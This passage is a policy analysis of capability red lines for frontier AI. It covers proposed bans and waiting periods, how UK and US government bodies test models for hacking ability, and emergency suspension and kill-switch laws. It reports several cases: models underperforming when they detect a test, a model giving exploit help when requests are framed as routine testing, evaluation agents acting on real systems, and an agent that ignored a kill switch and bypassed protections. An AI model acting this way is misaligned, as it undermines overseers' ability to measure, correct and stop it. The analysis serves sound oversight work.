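These counts warrant caution because the sample was small and non-random, one researcher developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to help classify participants' positions. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies were, so a different mix of participants could have changed the counts.

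### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar would ban AI systems that reach a certain level of overall ability. Their first summary, from early September 2026, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, the definition had narrowed to a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity.

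The change matters because a model could match people at many tasks long before it surpassed them at most tasks. The drafter must still specify which people to compare it with, since a model might outperform an average adult in most written subjects but lose to the best specialist in each. "Most domains" also requires a list of domains, and the result depends on whether chemistry counts as one or ten. The alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity, fits the danger much better, but testers cannot test it directly. They would have to infer it from smaller abilities, and the objection about concrete lines would apply again.

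The bill's temporary pause has a clearer trigger. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had staff and safety rules in place, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Unless the final rules made an exception, a developer that found a dangerous flaw in an existing model might be unable to fix it by retraining the model.

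People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. With penalties this severe, researchers need to know in advance whether their work is legal, but the definition of superintelligence gives them little help. The proposal is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). S. 2938, a less drastic Senate bill from 2025, would set up a federal testing programme whose tasks include helping Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, according to Congress.wiki.

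### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker reports that this wait applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but not to safety work.

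The wait starts with a new model, whether or not testers have found anything alarming, so no one has to identify when AI research becomes dangerous. If every generation had to wait before helping with the next, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day rule would allow six and a 90-day rule four. The rule would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last.

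"Advances the frontier" still needs a definition. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. A regulator would have to decide whether each one started a new waiting period, or only those that beat every earlier model on some agreed test. A company could also divide a large advance into small updates and claim that none of them was new. The exemption would also be hard to apply, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more capable.

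Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too weak or gives officials too much power. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, thought the waiting periods too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to judging models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, and feared that companies would continue as before with official approval. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei had explained how to control AI but not the regulator.

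Amodei opposes a full pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he expected to find this out in time. As a red line, the promise includes a consequence, stopping, but no test for when it applies. The waiting period is easier to enforce because it has a trigger, though a crude one.

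### How the trade-off with defence differs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists benefits as well as dangers for each category it tracks: discoveries and cures in biology, protection of vulnerable systems in cybersecurity, and faster access to helpful abilities from AI that improves itself. The benefits overlap with the dangers more in some categories than in others.

In cybersecurity, defensive and offensive uses overlap almost completely, because a defender and an intruder may need the same exploit. Biology leaves more room for a narrow line, because most medical researchers do not need help producing or releasing a weapon. A rule against that help would hinder them little, but it would hinder them more if it extended to general knowledge of how diseases spread, which vaccine researchers need. Defenders also usually take longer to respond in biology than in cybersecurity, since distributing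 a vaccine takes far longer than installing a software update. That is a reason to accept more false alarms from a biological line than from a hacking line.

A rule against evading shutdown would sacrifice few benefits. A hospital gains nothing from a model that resists its administrators, and the rule need not stop the model from managing other programs. Restricting automated AI research would sacrifice more because such research can also produce better safeguards, which is why Amodei exempts safety work. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice the widest range of benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, objected that the Sanders and Casar bill would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and scientific research. This objection is stronger against the pause, which could stop work on models nowhere near superintelligence, than against a ban on systems that nobody could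 control.

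## Testing whether a model is over the line

To apply even a carefully worded capability red line, someone has to turn it into tasks, run a model on them and decide what score counts as crossing it. Much of the public evidence from 2026 comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Turning the wording into tasks

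OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking leaves testers a lot to interpret. OpenAI explained in September 2026 that a model can reach this level in two ways. It can find and develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. To test the second condition, testers first have to decide which protections make a target "hardened", what counts as a new strategy and how much detail the goal may contain.

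Short tasks test one skill at a time, for example by asking the model to exploit a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 such tasks and sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten.

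A model might pass many short tasks and still fail to combine the skills they test, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. It has a deliberate route in and no defenders, so few people would call it hardened.

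AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), comes much closer to OpenAI's wording, with stronger security and no planted route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range's protections include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The model starts without a login, and its only instruction is to recover the scrambled password of the research network's administrator.

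The Zero Energy network had no security team to respond to alarms and no cloud services, which most organisations now use. AISI also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this network is a "hardened target", so a rule should settle the question before the test.

### Tools, budget and elicitation

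Testers then choose the model's tools and how long it may work. The software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again is called a scaffold. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that the match between scaffold and model changed performance by a factor of up to 2.6 in attack-and-defence exercises. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities. Such differences are one reason Jackson and colleagues recommend assessing the whole system, including its tools, instead of the model alone.

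Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Sometimes a small change to the prompt improves results. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt from the developer that asked for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, the model scored 5–10% lower.

The token budget can matter even more. AISI normally limits short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit, and cost $168. A test that stopped the model at 2.5 million tokens would almost certainly have recorded a failure. Tests for a red line should use a budget that reflects what an attacker could afford, which for many criminals is far more than $168.

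Tools can also inflate a score. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online. Testers can cut off the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers can go online.

### Comparing the model with people and choosing a score

A score of 60% means little unless readers know how hard the tasks are. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and used expert estimates for the others. AISI could then express a model's ability as the length of task it completes reliably. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

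A drafter could set a line in these units, such as an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert eight hours. But only six of AISI's tasks were that long, and AISI had timed people on few of them. If the experts it timed were slower than most, the line would be stricter than the drafter intended.

The choice of test can also change which models cross the line. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared five models on several tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code and scores how powerful an exploit it can build from each. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

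| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% | 90.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not available | 32% (estimated) | 90.4% |

A line at 50% on ExploitBench would have applied only to Mythos Preview. A line at 70% on CTF-Archive would have applied only to GPT-5.5, which exceeded it by half a point. The standard error of that score was 2.7 points, so GPT-5.5 could easily have fallen below the line on a second run. GPQA Diamond would be useless for separating these models because they all score above 90%.

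### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Breaking into a fair practice network once is enough to show that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have had the wrong tools, too few tokens or bad luck rather than a lack of ability. In August 2026, OpenAI said that preliminary results for its forthcoming Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. The testing company Irregular then examined the model. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

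In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These findings do not necessarily contradict Irregular's, because the targets were different. But a regulator who had taken Irregular's result as proof that GPT-6 Astra could not break into a well-protected network would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

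Chance adds to the problem. If a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all n attempts is:

> (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model fails 30 times out of 30. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the probability of 30 failures to 5%:

> (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

A model that fails 30 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of almost one in ten. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 74% chance (0.99^30) of failing all 30. Testers would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

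At $168 each, 299 attempts would cost about $50,000, which a regulator could afford. Repeated attempts on one network reduce the effect of luck, but they cannot correct for an unrepresentative network. Good networks are also slow to build. Zero Energy took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy, again at 95% confidence, but they don't support such a precise estimate for other networks. A single mistake can also affect every run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI plans to fix this and test separately from inside and outside the network. Until it does, the results are better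 evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they can get in.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why relying on a single type of test is risky. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A rule based on the exploit test alone might therefore have cleared a model that can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

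### Two kinds of error and who pays for them

How many successes count as crossing the line determines which mistakes the test produces. The table gives the probability that a model crosses the line under each of three possible rules.

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 | At least three in 10 | At least one in 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 79% |
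| 10% | 65% | 7% | 96% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A model that takes over the network 30% of the time would have a 38% chance of escaping the three-in-ten rule. This rate is realistic, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each solved The Last Ones in exactly three of ten attempts when AISI first reported their results. If a developer could run the test three times and submit the most favourable result, the chance would rise to 76%. Every attempt therefore has to count, including those the developer makes in private.

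If the test clears a dangerous model, the harm falls mainly on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients whose hospital loses its records. If it leads to restrictions on a harmless one, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful tool, possibly one that would have helped them find flaws in their own systems. Developers usually notice a mistaken restriction immediately and have good reason to contest it, while a mistaken clearance may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. A regulator will therefore probably hear more complaints about strict tests than about lenient ones.

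Even rare successes matter when attempts are cheap. A criminal who used a model with a 1% success rate to attack 100 similar networks would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one, at a cost of $16,800 ($168 per attempt). Real networks are harder to attack than practice ones, because failed attempts can set off alarms and lead the owner to block the attacker. In biology, each attempt might take months of laboratory work, so an attacker with a 1% success rate could make fewer attempts, though a single success could do far more damage.

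Using two thresholds can reduce both errors. A model that reaches the first threshold on a cheap, sensitive test goes on to a slower, more demanding one, and the restriction applies only if it reaches the second threshold there. Google has used an early-warning threshold like this. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for hacking, and it sped up work on safeguards in case a later version reached the critical level.

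### Testing with and without safeguards

Evaluators can turn a model's safeguards off to measure what it can do, or leave them on to measure what a user can get it to do. CAISI ran both kinds of test. To measure hacking ability in American models, it used versions without the developers' external filters, though it left the models' trained refusals in place. To measure safeguards, it used the versions available to the public.

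In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a published jailbreak. But it never refused on ten practical tasks that involved building an exploit without any stated criminal purpose. An attacker could therefore get help by describing the work as routine testing instead of stating a criminal purpose.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, only the test without safeguards should determine whether the model crosses the line, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 were incomplete by this standard because CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed.

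If the public will reach the model only through an API, the test should give some credit to its safeguards. A rule could allow the release of a model that is dangerous without its filters if testers cannot get past them within a fixed amount of effort. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that the time AISI's testers took to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. They still found one for every system they tested. OpenAI says that before it released GPT-6 Astra, it checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks.

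A regulator needs results from testing the model without safeguards, even if the model is offered only through an API. These results show how much harm could follow if someone found a jailbreak or stole the weights, and what the developer's own staff could do with an unfiltered version.

### How quickly the tests have worn out

Models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones". A newer version finished that range in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

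Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

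A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can no longer rank those models, but it may still work for a red line. If the law restricts any model that can take over a small, weakly defended network, The Last Ones can still identify such a model, even if many others have already solved it. Saturation becomes a problem when legislators want a higher line and no test is hard enough to show which models cross it. Tests of some skills are further from saturation than others. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 100% for simulated network attacks but only 52% for evading detection, the skill that matters most against a network that people are monitoring.

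Biological tests are harder to interpret because a good answer on paper may not lead to success in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as people with only the internet. AISI checked whether the plans were feasible in a real laboratory. It also found that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting failed experiments. These results, from December 2025, are more worrying than those of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, but planning and troubleshooting are only part of the work.

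CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2 produced evidence of weak safeguards, not of dangerous ability. The model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. DualChem, a newer test that Scale AI built with CAISI (now called CAISSI), covers accuracy as well as safeguards. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best models answered about 67% correctly. Scale AI kept the data out of circulation so that models could not have learned the answers in training.

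### Abilities that appear later or stay hidden

A model can cross a line after its developer has tested it. Users may build a better scaffold or allow more tokens for each attempt, and the developer may update the model without renaming it. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions of the model. Performance on AISI's ranges was still rising at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed, so its scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

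Besides setting the trigger with a margin of safety, a drafter can require new tests after major updates. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. A clearance might lapse, for instance, when someone publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score. Retesting works for an API model because the developer can withdraw it, but once the weights are published, a new test comes too late to restrict them.

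Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, or perform below their ability. Repeating the test helps little because a model may underperform every time. Testers can make tasks resemble ordinary work, compare the results with the model's performance elsewhere, and give it some training on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. None of these checks can prove that a test has measured a model's full ability.

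### Developers, auditors and governments as testers

Developers are in the best position to elicit a model's abilities, since they know how they trained it and can test it before anyone else. They also have the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date.

Vague company thresholds make this conflict of interest harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues gave company frameworks a median score of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness was avoidable. No company published estimates of the probability and severity of the risks it had modelled. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework, but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released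 the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

Outside auditors could provide a check. Brundage and colleagues want them to have secure access to confidential information, including the inner workings of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice. The second relies less on the company's own statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

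An auditor who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to fail that developer's model. To limit this, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. A separate body would inspect the auditors, as already happens with the accountants who audit listed American companies. Brundage and colleagues designed the proposal for models whose weights stay private, so much of it would not apply to open-weight developers.

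Governments don't depend on developers for fees, and they can keep test questions secret, as the United States did in 2026. Developers then cannot check the result. Government testers may also get access late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after anyone could download the model. CAISI and AISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

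Government tests can also go wrong. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation in 2026, and in a few runs they acted against real people and systems outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations. A law that required government clearance before every release would need to specify whether developers wait out such a pause, use another approved tester or release the model untested.

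## Deciding what follows when a model crosses the line

When a model crosses a capability red line, six main consequences can follow, from a notice to the government to a ban on building such models. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, with the proof and procedure that would probably suit each.

| Consequence | Proof that should be enough | Who should order it | How fast it should act | How the developer can challenge it |
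|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to government | Reasonable belief that the model has crossed the line | Nobody; the law requires it | Within three days | In court, if the government seeks a fine |
| Required safeguards | A test result over the line | The regulator | Within weeks | Appeal to the regulator, then a court |
| Review before release | Training compute or spending above a set level | Nobody; the law requires it | Before release, by a fixed deadline | Ask a court to enforce the deadline |
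| Access for approved users only | Repeated successes in tests, and evidence that the public version's safeguards fail | The regulator | Within days | A quick hearing, then a court |
| Suspension | The same, plus reasons why a narrower order would not work | A senior official at first, then a court | The same day | A court hearing within days |
| Ban on development | Broad expert agreement that no known safeguards would be enough | The legislature | Months or years | A constitutional challenge, or a campaign for repeal |

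How much stronger the proof for a severe measure has to be depends on the costs. An order is worth making if:

> p > C ÷ H

Here p is the probability that the finding is right, C is the cost of the order, and H is the harm it would prevent if the finding is right. Suppose a model that really can bring down a power grid creates a 5% chance of a $10 billion attack over the next 45 days, so H is $500 million. Limiting the model to approved users might cost $50 million, which would be worthwhile if the finding had more than a 10% chance of being right. A full suspension might cost $300 million, so that chance would have to be above 60%. Notifying the government might prevent only 1% of the harm, but at a cost of $100,000 it would be worthwhile if the chance were above 2%.

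These figures are invented, and the method works badly for irreversible harms. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objects to treating frontier AI like an ordinary workplace hazard because a mistake could mean permanently losing control over the future. Even a small chance of such a loss would make H enormous and justify a suspension on weak proof. But the same argument could justify suspending almost any model, so officials would still have to estimate that chance.

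### Notice, safeguards and review

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody gets hurt, unlike under California and New York law. Loss of control over a model would also count, but a dangerous test result alone would not. The department might learn of such a result from a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, an outside evaluator or the report that accompanies a release. A drafter who wants prompt notice of a crossed red line would have to add it to the list of reportable events.

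The bill is less strict about safeguards. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. If the evaluator recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. This part of the bill penalizes developers for failing to respond, but apparently not for refusing to make the changes. The evaluator also applies a loose standard, accepting a model's risks if its expected benefits outweigh them.

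Several proposals would require a review before release. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers disclose information to an Energy Department programme before deploying a system, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that under the blueprint CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline.

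That deadline protects developers from a slow or hostile agency, but it also means that an understaffed agency lets models through untested. If developers instead had to wait until the agency finished, staff shortages would block releases. A compromise is to let developers release a model only to approved users if the agency misses the deadline.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and the company's internal use as well as public release. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model, and could depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore limit a model to approved defenders without shutting it down.

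The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, but it also counts non-public help with a cyber weapon. It therefore covers a case that California's law misses, in which a gang directs each stage of an attack itself. An "imminent" risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires only that the foreseeable risk already exists, not that an attack is about to happen, though a court might read it more narrowly.

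An emergency order has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without hearing the developer first if there is no time. It lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

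The power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which leaves a large gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold. The department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap would widen as training becomes more efficient. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Anthropic's draft and California's report

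Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., decide whether to suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

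Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but the wording favours the developer.

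Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended involving a court as a guard against abuse of a substantial government power. Cimino agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power, and noted that a court could also halt a company's internal use of a model. thezvi, who quotes this defence, called the coverage of internal use a big improvement over earlier rules but thought the order was backwards, and that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

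In a report of November 16, 2026, California's Government Operations Agency proposed letting state officials order emergency shutdowns of AI models. Officials could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. California does not have this power now and would need legislation to create it.

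The federal bills would affect that plan differently. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it does not mention state emergency orders. California might therefore keep the power to halt models but lose the licensed evaluators it would rely on for evidence. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk.

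Both federal texts would also limit other agencies. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, might still use export controls, as the government did against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic's position on this is unclear. CNA reports that its draft explicitly bars other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

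### A model that can probably disable a power grid

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already on the market can probably disable a regional power grid. The developer offers the model only through an API, trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and is large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | California's report |
|---|---|---|---|
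| Who can stop the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | State officials |
| Earliest stop | Monday | When the judge rules | Monday |
| Proof | A preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk, which the judge assesses independently | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat |
| When a judge can review it | After a final order, which may take 45 days | Before the model stops | As soon as the developer sues |

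The evaluator first has to express the finding in the law's terms. Much of a blackout's cost is lost business, but the FRONTIER Act and California's existing law count only property damage or loss towards the $1 billion threshold. Burnt-out transformers and spoiled food would count, while a closed factory's missed sales probably would not. It might be easier to show that a long winter blackout would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

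Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary by Thursday. If the evaluator reports the risk on Monday, the Secretary can stop the model that day, and a finding of "probably" is likely to be enough for a preliminary determination. But the bill does not require the Secretary to act.

The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within another 30. At the hearing, the Secretary, who made the order, must show that adequate evidence supports it, but also appoints the hearing officer. If the developer asks on Monday, the order ends by day 37 unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. Only then can the developer go to court, except with constitutional claims. A Secretary who let the order lapse could keep a model off the market for several weeks without defending the decision to a judge.

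Anthropic's draft would also give the evaluator 72 hours after the assessment ends to report. The department would then have to prepare its own case while the model stayed available. The department might struggle to prove imminence, because a test of what the model can do doesn't show that anyone is about to attack a grid.

Courts can act within weeks, which is fast for a lawsuit but perhaps too slow when a power grid is threatened. Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March 2026 for declaring it a threat to the supply chain and won a preliminary injunction the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A temporary restraining order would be quicker, and thezvi notes that workplace safety law already lets a court issue one without notice to the employer.

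California's officials could act one day, and the developer could challenge them in court the next. However, "compelling evidence" is a demanding standard, and a finding that the model can "probably" disable a grid might not meet it. The duty to use the least restrictive measure would help. Officials might first order the developer to refuse requests about grid equipment and suspend customers whose identity it had not verified, then order a full shutdown if testers could still get past those limits.

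A fourth proposal combines a quick order with a prompt court decision. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let a senior federal official issue an immediate order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. If it does, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ran out. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In the example, the government could stop the model on Monday but would have to file its case by Thursday. This is probably the best of the four procedures for a fast-moving danger, because it puts the burden of going to court on the government.

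### Whether the developer can switch it off

These orders are useful only if the developer can carry them out. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several other protections before staff stopped it manually.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to build the technical capacity to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million from the relevant technology, and models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

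Under the House bill described in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. These figures are much lower than California's, but the harm must already have happened. Monday's finding about the power grid would not be enough to justify an order. The bill is better at stopping a disaster from getting worse than at enforcing a capability red line.

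A sudden shutdown can also cause harm, since companies and hospitals may have built the model into their systems. TechRepublic suggests that businesses keep a second model ready. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to rehearse a shutdown, and by slowing the model or limiting its functions instead of shutting it down where that would be enough. A shutdown switch and rehearsals would not help once the model's weights were public.

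### Stopping development

A suspension usually concerns one model and ends when the danger has passed. A ban on development covers models that nobody has built yet, so test results cannot directly show that they are dangerous. The case for a ban rests on trends and on arguments about what future systems could do, which is why a legislature should probably decide. Sanders and Casar's bill takes this approach to superintelligence.

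Temporary orders can have a similar effect. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a final order against developing a model and renew the order every 90 days, with no limit on the number of renewals. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover altered versions of the model and later models that learned largely from the model's outputs. Each renewal would need a new finding, which a developer could challenge in court, but the court could overturn the finding only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

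Courts may also impose a ban at the request of states. thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. They also want to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that the models share human values. No test can currently establish that, so such an order could last indefinitely.

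### Automatic triggers or official judgment

All the emergency powers above leave the decision to a person. A law could instead make the consequence automatic: if a model took over the practice network in three of ten attempts, access would immediately be limited to approved users.

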